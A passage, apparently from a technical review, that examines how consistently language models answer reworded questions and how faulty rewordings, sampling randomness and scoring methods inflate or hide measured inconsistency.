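Other chains drift very little. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models reword 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, keeping the most probable of ten candidates each time. The models soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. On a scale where 1 means every output exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored lowest, at 0.60. In one chain, a sentence about the filibuster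 preventing 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition" settled into versions about "dominating" or "overpowering" the minority.

Randomness probably explains much of the difference. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran 50 rounds on single sentences. When the models always took the most probable next word, they typically fell into short loops, such as alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When the models chose words partly at random, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Mohamed and colleagues saw a similar effect on factual accuracy when text was translated into French and back. With almost no randomness, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at the highest randomness setting it kept falling. Instructions matter too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025)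 reports that when models passed a message along a chain, its meaning decayed significantly faster when the experimenters removed an instruction to be accurate.

Most of these experiments used small models that are now old, and similarity scores can miss a change that matters. More recently, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied one such change by comparing how certain a text sounded before and after up to five rounds of paraphrasing. They used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which they chose for hedges such as "suggests." Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrases of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals in 20% of cases after one round and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain stayed about the same. On the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A language model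 made these comparisons, and its agreement with the consensus of human raters was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.47), though the average rater did worse (0.34).

In this way, a chain could lead from "may" to "is" with no obviously bad link. Checking each link can miss the change when it comes with a lot of harmless rewording. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted a single change in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent." Four models then judged whether the meaning had survived, once with the rest of the passage intact and once with the rest reworded. Rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge, and no passage moved from approval to rejection. In a sample of 24 rewrites, 20 may have contained further shifts in meaning, which should have given the judges more reason to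 object. Giving the judges a short checklist, with items such as frequency and certainty, removed most of the wrongful approvals.

A tester who needs long chains should therefore compare each wording with the original as well as with its predecessor. However, the experiments can't show that chains stay close to the original. The proof needs only one path between two questions, but each experiment follows whatever path a particular model happens to take, and none of them directed the model from question 1 to question 6.

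### A fixed list helps, up to a point

The proof assumes the requirement holds at every link. A local specification drops that assumption, since it compares rewordings only with the questions on the tester's list. If question 1 is the only one on the list, the model must treat question 2 like question 1, but it may treat question 3 differently from question 2.

The problem returns when two listed questions share a paraphrase. If a and b have different right answers and w counts as a paraphrase of both, the specification requires f(a) = f(w) = f(b), so no model can meet it and answer both questions correctly. This could easily happen with questions 1 and 6, because a paraphraser might turn either one into "How long should I leave between ibuprofen and alcohol?"

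Leino and colleagues prove the numerical counterpart. If a classifier gives two points different labels, and each label holds everywhere within a distance ε of its point, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Testers who work with text usually have no such distance to measure, but they can check whether any generated rewording appears under two originals with different answers. Finding none doesn't rule out an overlap among rewordings the paraphraser never produced.

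### Cutting, counting and sliding

One way to cut the chain is to sort all questions into classes and require equal answers only within a class. Any sorting that separates questions 1 and 6 must also separate some neighboring pair. If the cut falls in the middle, a model may answer "10 hours" to question 3 and "24 hours" to question 4, although the two differ only in the order of two nouns. The specification was supposed to forbid that kind of sensitivity. The position of the cut can also be arbitrary, since some clustering methods produce different classes when the texts arrive in a different order.

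Limiting the number of rewriting steps seems less drastic, but in a specification the limit alone does not block the proof. A rule that covers every pair within three steps also covers every pair within one step, so the same proof still applies. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) calls transitivity a strong property for paraphrases, especially in noisy text, and follows chains only up to a preset length when generating extra training pairs.

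The limit must be paired with a fixed list of questions. If the list contains questions 1 and 6 and the limit is two steps, question 1's neighborhood extends to question 3 and question 6's extends to question 4, so there is no conflict. With a limit of three steps, the neighborhoods overlap and a correct model cannot meet the specification. The meaning of the questions does not make two the right limit, and a tester who chooses it again allows different answers to questions 3 and 4.

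A third possibility is to let outputs change a little at each step. This works when both the meaning and the answer vary smoothly, as when a claim goes from "often" to "usually" to "almost always" and the model's confidence in it gradually falls. It works badly for the ibuprofen chain. Going from 10 hours to 24 in five equal steps, the model would answer questions 2 to 5 with 12.8, 15.6, 18.4 and 21.2 hours, none of which is the advice for either order. A graded rule also needs a measure of how far apart two wordings are, and testers usually use sentence embeddings for this.

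### Letting the model abstain

Leino and colleagues keep the requirement on every pair of nearby inputs but give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, which means it declines to answer. Two outputs agree if they are the same or at least one is ⊥. They call a model globally robust if its outputs agree on any two inputs within ε of each other.

This blocks the chain argument because agreement between outputs is now only a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive. "10 hours" agrees with an abstention (⊥), and ⊥ agrees with "24 hours," but "10 hours" doesn't agree with "24 hours." A chain can therefore pass through an abstention and end at a different answer.

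To build such a model, they start with an ordinary classifier and calculate an upper limit on how fast its score for each label can change as the input changes. The new model abstains if another label could overtake the top-scoring one within a distance of ε/2. To prove that the new model is globally robust, they take two inputs within ε of each other that both receive an answer. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so the original classifier must give it the same label as both inputs. The two inputs therefore have the same label.

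Texts have no midpoints. No wording lies exactly halfway between questions 3 and 4. But a simpler rule works for any relation P:

g(x) = f(x) if f(y) = f(x) for every y with P(x, y); otherwise g(x) = ⊥.

Suppose P(x, y) holds and g answers both questions. Since g answers x, f gives the same output on every wording related to x, including y. So g(x) = f(x) = f(y) = g(y). The argument doesn't use transitivity, or even symmetry. The midpoint in the original proof let Leino and colleagues check a neighborhood of half the size, which meant less work and fewer abstentions.

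If f answers "10 hours" to questions 1 to 3 and "24 hours" to the rest, g abstains on questions 3 and 4. Abstaining on either one would have been enough, but the rule applies to each question separately, so it can't select just one. The result is sensible here because neither question makes the order clear, and a good abstention would ask which came first. This is partly luck, since the rule abstains where the model's answers change, which may not be where the questions are unclear. If f switched to "24 hours" at question 2, g would abstain on question 1, even though it is clear, and would tell people asking question 3 to wait a day.

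A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so a pass means little unless we also know what share of questions the model answered correctly. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the method of Leino and colleagues gave a correct and certified label for 63% of images at a fairly large radius, then a record. The other 37% received a wrong label or none.

With text, it is also impossible to list every wording related to a question, so a real system would have to check a sample of rewordings for each question it receives. Even if f is deterministic, the proof then covers a related pair only when the sample for one question includes the other. Two users could still get different answers if neither user's wording is in the sample for the other's question.

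## How often do models change their answers when a question is reworded?

Published rates range from about 2% of questions to nearly half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, but some comes from what the testers chose to count.

In an early test called ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-family models, which predict missing words, the same factual statements in different wordings. The models often gave contradictory answers. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaRel as 328 rewordings covering 38 kinds of fact, with consistency that was poor and varied a lot between kinds of fact. People curated the rewordings by hand, so careless rewording is an unlikely explanation for the contradictions.

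Later tests, such as RoParQ, mostly used multiple-choice questions. Faghih and colleagues wanted to know what happens when newer models write their own answers.

### Building the rewordings

The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times. Some requests included a suggested structural change, such as reordering the clauses, and others specified a tone, such as casual or inquisitive.

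Each rewording then had to pass three filters. It and the original had to share less than 80% of the words in the shorter question. GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that both questions had the same intent and assumptions. Finally, an entailment model had to find that each question followed from the other, with a score of at least 0.75.

Five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing." They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

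Those are high rates for judgments of this kind, but small error rates add up when each question has many rewordings. GSM8K questions had 8.44 rewordings on average. If 7.6% of those were faulty and the faults were spread randomly across questions, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording. The real share is probably lower, because faults are likely to cluster on questions that are hard to reword.

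### What to count

The 13 models answered every wording with deterministic decoding, which means always taking the most probable next word. On the two factual benchmarks, language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Answers on the two mathematical benchmarks could only be correct or incorrect.

For a single question, let L₀ be the label of the answer to the original wording, L₁ to Lₖ the labels for the rewordings, and M the most common label. Each measure is the share of questions that meet a condition:

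| Measure | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Mismatch rate | L₀ ≠ M |
| Flip rate | M ≠ correct, among questions where L₀ = correct |
| Sets with conflict | Lᵢ ≠ Lⱼ for some i and j |
| Correct on any wording | Lᵢ = correct for at least one i |
| Correct on all wordings | Lᵢ = correct for every i |

Suppose a model gets the original question wrong, three rewordings right and a fourth wrong. The question counts as a mismatch, as a set with conflict and as correct on any wording, but not as correct on all wordings. The flip rate excludes it because the original answer was wrong. Faghih and colleagues also report a reverse flip rate for such cases, where the original answer was not correct but the most common one is.

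### Stable scores, unstable answers

Average accuracy on the rewordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. The labels on individual questions changed much more often. Here are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1: mismatch | GPT-4.1: conflict | Qwen3-0.6B: mismatch | Qwen3-0.6B: conflict |
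| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 13.9% | 29.7% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 15.1% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| MATH-500 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

The conflict figures are apparently based only on comparisons among the rewordings, without the original question. Qwen3-0.6B has more mismatches than conflicts on SimpleQA, which would be impossible if the original were included, because every mismatch would then also be a conflict.

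The highest rates in the study, 23% for mismatch and 47% for conflict, come from small Qwen3 models. The kinds of mismatch differed between benchmarks. On MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B switched between right and wrong answers on 23.3% of 129 questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1%, but its accuracy stayed at 16.9%. Its flip rates imply that it lost a correct answer on about 5.7% of questions and gained one on another 5.7%. The other half of its mismatches were switches between answering wrongly and not answering.

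The same distinction matters for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where its flip rate was 31.9%. After rewording, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 55.8% to 65.6%, while the share it got wrong fell from 24.4% to 18.1%. Rewording seems to have made the model more cautious, which for most users is a milder problem than contradicting itself.

A low mismatch rate can also be a sign of poor performance. Llama-3.1-8B had a mismatch rate of only 2.6% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 96% of the questions. Similarly, Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested small models on four routine jobs for AI agents, such as deciding whether a command is safe to run, and reworded each prompt three times. Rewording never changed whether a model passed, because all 112 combinations of model, task and wording failed.

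Faghih and colleagues also checked whether bad rewordings explained their results. On GSM8K, they kept only the rewordings that GPT-5 accepted as well, which raised agreement with human judges from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They conclude that the overall pattern survived, and it did. But the effect on individual models was uneven:

| Model | Mismatch, original filters | Mismatch, with GPT-5 added |
| --- | --- | --- |
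| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

The stricter filter removed a third to a half of the measured mismatches for the two GPT models but made little difference for the weaker models. This would be expected if faulty rewordings cause a small, roughly fixed number of mismatches, which matters more when a model makes few mistakes of its own. GPT-5 may also have rejected some valid but unusual rewordings, so some of the removed mismatches may have been real.

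Larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can help a model correct a misreading of the problem, but it probably can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

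### The more wordings, the worse the score

Being correct on all wordings sounds like the natural measure of reliability, but it depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly each time, independently of the wording. It is then correct on all five of five wordings with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With n wordings:

| Wordings (n) | Average accuracy | Correct on all (0.9ⁿ) | Sets with conflict (1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ) |
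| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 88% |

This model isn't sensitive to wording at all, yet a tester who tried 20 wordings would report conflicting answers on 88% of questions. The share of questions answered correctly on at least one wording has the opposite bias, since it rises toward 100% as wordings are added. So neither figure can be compared between studies that use different numbers of rewordings.

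Real errors are far from independent. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was correct on 76.3% of the original questions, on 58.5% in every wording and on 85.7% in at least one. Its average accuracy over all wordings was 73.7%. If it had that chance on every question independently, it would be correct on all of five wordings only 22% of the time. The much higher real figure means that many questions are safe in any wording and the trouble is concentrated in the rest. (The corresponding figure for GSM8K is uncertain, because two tables in the paper give 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1.)

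Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess an answer such as a capital city correctly. This argument is convincing for questions with thousands of possible answers, but less so when there are only a few plausible answers and the model gets nine attempts.

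Researchers tried to recover this knowledge by having models reword each question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers. But while GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answering more often.

A fairer measure for comparing studies is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get different labels. It also best fits the specification, which is a requirement on pairs of wordings. In the example above, this chance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, however many wordings the tester uses. For GPT-4.1, Faghih and colleagues estimate it at 0.14 on SimpleQA, 0.10 on TruthfulQA, 0.08 on GSM8K and 0.03 on MATH-500. Their formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, which makes the estimates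 slightly too low for small sets of wordings.

### Medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 openly available models, about half of them with medical training, on 200 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reframing the question, but left the answer options unchanged. A rewording passed the first check if at least two of three entailment models judged that it and the original question entailed each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the rewordings that passed, leaving 1,761 of the initial 2,000.

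Models chose a different option than they had for the original question on 7% to 17% of rewordings, depending on the model and dataset. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. The second range is higher partly because each question had about nine rewordings.

On the harder dataset, MedQA, the lowest figure came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had few correct answers to lose: it got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing would get 20%. The highest came from a medical version of Qwen3-8B, although it was the most accurate model at 72%. Medical training made no consistent difference to stability.

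Some of the instability came from compressing each model's parameters to four bits, which the researchers did to save memory. When they reran eight of the models at full precision, Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice on 3% of rewordings in the easier dataset, down from 7%, and the share of questions it got right in some wordings and wrong in others fell from 20% to 12%. Most other changes were smaller, and a few were increases.

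Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into lay language caused the most changes in answers, while abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice caused fewer. The models may depend on familiar phrasing, or the first two kinds of rewording may be the most likely to alter the meaning. The clinician rejected only 15 of 1,776 rewordings, which counts against the second explanation. But this was one person's judgment, and in the earlier study of patients' questions, doctors disagreed on about one pair in eight.

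### Is a new setting a paraphrase?

In the studies so far, the testers tried to keep the content of the question the same. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of changes in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*. They took 19 multi-step problems in science, mathematics and economics and gave seven models eight versions of each: unchanged, paraphrased, with the facts reordered, expanded, shortened, placed in an academic setting, placed in a business setting, and contrasted with other scenarios. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b was the least stable, at 27.0%.

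The 79.6% figure is the share of responses the study counted as stable, not the share of answers that stayed the same. The study used sentence embeddings to calculate each response's similarity to a reference solution, and counted the response as stable if this similarity changed by less than 0.05. This test could pass two solutions that differ only in the final number and fail two correct solutions written in different styles. The percentages also match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times all eight versions, so they may include the unchanged version and the contrast version, which the researchers describe as not strictly meaning-preserving.

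The study provides weak evidence for its main finding, that larger models are less stable. The larger of the two Qwen3 models was less stable, scoring 69.7%. But by the same measure, the larger model was more stable in both other families with two sizes, with 67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes and 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss. The study also used only 19 problems and one run per version, and Faghih and colleagues found the opposite trend within Qwen3.

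The academic and business versions raise a harder problem for a specification, because a change of setting can change what the answer is for, and so which answer is right. Suppose a question says that 12 jars fit in a box and asks how many boxes 100 jars make. In an exercise on fractions, 8⅓ is a good answer. If a warehouse manager is asking in order to buy boxes, the answer is 9.

Adding a setting therefore adds information, even if it is often irrelevant. Under the Turku labels, a framed question would get the directional flag at best, because it is more detailed than the original. A tester can still require the same answer, but only because the setting doesn't matter for that problem, which someone has to check for each one. In this study the two framings did little harm, with a median change near zero for most models. Leaving them out would probably make the models look less stable. The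 contrast version lowered every model's average score, so leaving it out would make them look more stable.

### Asking the same question twice

De Zarzà and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, and how much this alone can change a model's choices is clear from *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the study that found no reliable shift after rewording 262 prompts. Its prompts describe a choice such as whether to move a Labrador standing safely in five centimetres of water or first rescue an e-book reader that has just fallen in. The researchers counted how often a model put the person or animal first. They ran each wording four times:

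| Model | Person or animal first: original | Reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points | Prompts where the choice varied across four runs of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 | 35.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 | 37.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 | 35.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 | 9.8% |

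The last column covers all 285 original prompts. For three of the four models, more than a third of the prompts produced conflicting choices with no rewording at all. Someone who had asked these models four different wordings and found conflict on 35% of prompts might have blamed the wording for all of it. (Jev chooses between labeled options, and the researchers varied the labels and the order of the criteria between runs, so its figure isn't purely random variation.)

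The intervals also make the result less reassuring, because Jev's is wide enough to allow a drop of 22 points and DeepSeek's barely includes zero.

A repeat baseline separates the two sources of disagreement. Let p(a|x) be the probability that a model gives answer a to wording x. The chance that two runs disagree is then:

within one wording: W(x) = 1 − Σ p(a|x)²

between two wordings: B(x, y) = 1 − Σ p(a|x) p(a|y)

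where each sum covers all possible answers. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two wordings from the disagreement between them gives:

B(x, y) − ½[W(x) + W(y)] = ½ Σ [p(a|x) − p(a|y)]²

The right side is zero exactly when the model gives each answer with the same probability under both wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 to one wording and 0.6 to the other, and otherwise "no." Runs on different wordings disagree 44% of the time, but runs on the same wording disagree 32% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, an average of 40%. Only four points are due to the rewording. A tester who left out the baseline would report 44 points, eleven times the correct figure. Counting disagreements is also insensitive, since a 20-point shift in the answer produces only a four-point excess. Comparing how often each answer occurs would show the shift more directly.

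Deterministic decoding, which Faghih and colleagues used, makes W(x) zero or close to it, so random sampling can't explain a change between wordings. But it exaggerates small effects. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and rewording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer reverses under deterministic decoding, whereas someone sampling from the model would barely notice a difference. Rates measured with deterministic decoding therefore shouldn't be compared directly with rates measured with sampling.

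The baseline matters even more for open-ended writing, where no two replies are likely to match exactly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each reply 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time." In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average sentence-embedding similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired replies from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They also give examples of paraphrases of a request leading to replies that shared whole phrases.

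Suppose replies to two wordings of a question have an average similarity of 0.8. If replies to the same wording average 0.9, the rewording has made a difference. If they also average 0.8, there is no sign that it has. A comparison with random pairs would suggest near-perfect invariance in both cases. High similarity may also mean only that the model writes much the same thing whatever the details of the request.

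### Newer models

Most of these figures are for models that are now well behind the frontier. The newest models in Faghih and colleagues' main results are GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, both from 2025, and no model in the medical study has more than 8 billion parameters.

The evidence on 2026 models is much narrower. Three of the four models in the table above are general-purpose models from that year, but the rewording check covered only one kind of decision, reported only overall rates and used each model's lowest reasoning setting. The same study included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 but left them out of the rewording check. At their lowest settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices varied across four runs of the same prompt on 7.7% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 5's on 11.6%, so random variation would interfere less with a rewording test on them.

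The trends within Qwen3 suggest that newer models, which are more capable and often reason before answering, should change their answers less on mathematics when a question is reworded. The trends give less reason to expect this on obscure facts. Reasoning also affects how often answers vary when the wording stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro's choices varied on 35% of prompts with reasoning off and on 11% at its low setting, so a tester has to repeat the original wording at the same reasoning setting as the rewordings.

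## How much of the measured inconsistency comes from the test itself?

In a typical test of paraphrase invariance, the tester generates rewordings, filters out the bad ones, runs the model on the rest and compares the answers. A mistake at any step can produce a false violation, which is a reported violation that isn't the model's fault. Some mistakes instead hide real violations.

### Reading the violations by hand

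The obvious check is to read the reported violations and decide which are real. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did this in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, as part of a much larger study that collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. One is paraphrasing. Others replace words with synonyms, add typing errors or insert an irrelevant sentence, and a few make a change that should alter the answer, such as adding a negation.

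The study covers about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all old models by now. The tests used four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring how positive a text is, and identifying how two things in a text are related. The failure rate averaged 18% across the 36 relations tested, but it was 0% for some and 80% for one. The paraphrasing relation failed in 17% of its 23,262 tests.

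For the manual check, they drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and divided them among the three authors. They judged 62% of these violations to be real. They report checking 967 violations in their results section but 937 in their introduction. The higher number fits the sampling better because it is closer to the maximum of 972, which is three violations for each of three models on 108 pairings of task and relation.

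Faulty rewording was the most common cause of false violations. One tool meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Whether a synonym is harmless can also depend on the task, as with the star ratings mentioned earlier. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in "What's the tallest building?" shouldn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in "The movie was great" could reasonably raise a sentiment score.

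Cho and colleagues explain why testers of language programs should expect this. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x, and a tester can compute −x exactly, so any difference between the results is a bug. No exact operation produces a paraphrase, so someone has to judge, for each violation, whether the two inputs were related. They made that judgment themselves, apparently with one author per violation. Because people often disagree about paraphrases, a stricter reader might well have put the figure below 62%, and a more lenient one above it.

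### How many bad rewordings get through?

Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases for that study, and nobody formally validated them. Most of the tests in the previous section used filters to remove bad rewordings. Audits of the rewordings that pass such filters have produced very different figures.

Some of the lowest estimates of how many rewordings change the meaning come from using a model as the judge. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used one model to reword sentences and another to score each rewording's faithfulness from 0 to 1, keeping only those above 0.95. A second judge model rejected only 1% to 2% of these. But both judges were OpenAI models and no independent human raters checked the rewordings, so the rejection rate may be low partly because both judges miss the same changes in meaning.

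The results of human checks vary more. The reviewers in Faghih and colleagues' study agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of pairs. But in a study of robot instructions, one author judged that 78 of 240 accepted rewordings, about a third, changed the task.

An audit of paraphrases can also give different results depending on how it measures similarity. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The rewordings were very close by sentence embeddings, with an average similarity of 0.93. But when people rated whether two versions asked for the same evaluation task, the average rating was only 76 out of 100.

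Subasic and colleagues interpret a score of 76 out of 100 as high equivalence. However, the raters largely agreed (a kappa of 0.78), so the 24-point gap is probably not just noise. In one pair, the first version requires a response to be "understandable" and the second requires it to be "clear and easy to comprehend." A dense contract could meet the first requirement but not the second.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models answer surveys, including yes-or-no questions about values that came with ready-made rewordings. Before seeing any model's results, they listed wordings that change how much a question covers or how strongly it is put, such as replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary." They used the list to remove 19 of 108 pairs of questions and rewordings (18%). No people rated the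 pairs, so they may have missed other faults or removed some harmless rewordings.

A rewording can also keep the right answer and still be unfair. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, audited 400 rewordings written by a small Qwen3 model. Six stopped mid-sentence. Thirteen used different numbers from the original to express equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade".

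The more interesting fault is called reasoning leakage. In one question, someone has "five pen pals and stopped writing to two," while the rewording mentions "the remaining 3," which already does the subtraction. If a model answers only the reworded question correctly, the test counts this as sensitivity to wording, but the model may be bad at arithmetic. Checking that both questions have the same correct answer wouldn't catch this.

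### Why a few bad rewordings matter so much

Even if a filter lets through only 5% of bad rewordings, the ones that get through make up a larger share of the violations than of the rewordings, because bad rewordings are much more likely than good ones to change a model's answer.

If 50 of 1,000 accepted rewordings are faulty, a model might change its answer on 40 of the faulty ones, often correctly, and on 5% of the 950 sound ones, or about 48. The tester would then report 88 violations, 45% of them false. If a better model changed its answer on only 1% of the sound rewordings, it would have about 10 real violations and the same 40 false ones, so 80% of its reported violations would be false.

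These numbers are invented, but they fit the uneven effect of the stricter filter in Faghih and colleagues' study. They also suggest that a filter good enough for 2023 models may be too lenient for current ones.

### Running the model

Random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, removes most of this variation but not all of it. Subasic and colleagues ran identical judging prompts five times. Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

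A natural precaution is to repeat each failed test and keep only the violations that recur. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the original run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten and 28% failed every time. They take this as evidence that the failures are mostly not due to chance.

But a violation that recurs isn't necessarily real. Among the hand-checked violations, 46% caused by faulty rewordings recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real ones. This is to be expected when a faulty rewording changes the question, because a model that answers both questions correctly will keep giving two different answers. Violations caused by errors in comparing the outputs recurred much less often (0% to 11%, depending on the type), since the model may phrase its answer differently next time.

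Keeping only the violations that recur in all ten runs would slightly lower the share that are real, from 62% to about 60%, because it would throw out 79% of the real violations and 77% of the false ones.

Measured inconsistency also depends on how the tester presents the questions. In the values survey, each model received all five wordings of a question in a single request and returned its answers as a list. A model that can see the other wordings can notice that they belong together and repeat its answer. The nine models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight of them gave the same answer across all the rewordings that Chidichimo and colleagues kept, and the ninth did so about 90% of the time. These results don't establish that recent models have nearly solved the problem, because they don't show whether five users who each typed one of the wordings would get the same reply.

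People who answered the same questions kept the same answer across rewordings only about 85% of the time. Ordinary human inconsistency may explain some of the changed answers. In another of the benchmark's datasets, people gave the same answer to exact duplicates of a personality item only about 73% of the time, though those items had five answer options instead of two.

A model can also misread the question. One of the personality items was "Tell the truth," which respondents had to rate as a description of themselves. In 478 of 512 requests, Gemma 4 31B gave no rating and asked for a phrase to rate, apparently because it read the item as an instruction. Chidichimo and colleagues recorded these as missing answers. If a rewording test counted a missing answer as a different answer, almost any rewording that the model recognized as an item would produce a violation.

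### Comparing the answers

Much of the inconsistency in some older results comes from scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in how they worded the instructions, labeled the options and asked for the answer, while the questions stayed the same.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used a rigid method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead let the model write its answer and had a judge model compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (They also give a range of 0.17 for the second set of scores, but this must be a mistake, because 12 scores with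 that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

An accuracy of 25% is about what guessing would get with four options. A model that scores 90% with one template is unlikely to have lost all of its scientific knowledge with another, so the scoring method probably failed to recognize its answers. Fixing this doesn't necessarily require a judge model, since on competition mathematics a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

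Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their conclusion is convincing for the large swings in accuracy, but a good deal of inconsistency remained in their own human check. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the 300 questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The figure ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA.

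On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. This includes 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions in the sample, which Gemma 2 answered. Its accuracy on that benchmark barely changed, so it must have gained about as many correct answers under one template as it lost.

The 27% sounds worse than it is, because one odd answer out of 12 is enough to count. The published figures also put limits on how often two randomly chosen templates give different results:

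- If the 12 results for a question aren't all the same, at least 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree, which is one in six. The average over all questions is therefore at least 0.27 ÷ 6, or 4.5%.
- The kappa across templates was 0.813. With only two possible results, the disagreement rate equals (1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. Since 2p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.5, the rate is at most 9.3%.

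Between 4.5% and 9.3% of pairs disagreed, even when people did the grading. Some of these disagreements may be grading errors. If graders made random mistakes on 1% of answers, about 11% of questions with 12 identical results would appear to have mixed results. A majority vote among graders should have kept the real effect smaller.

The study also provides little evidence about reworded questions, because its templates changed only the instructions and format. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and used language models to grade answers on the factual benchmarks, so rigid scoring can't explain the mismatches they found there.

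### Judges make mistakes too

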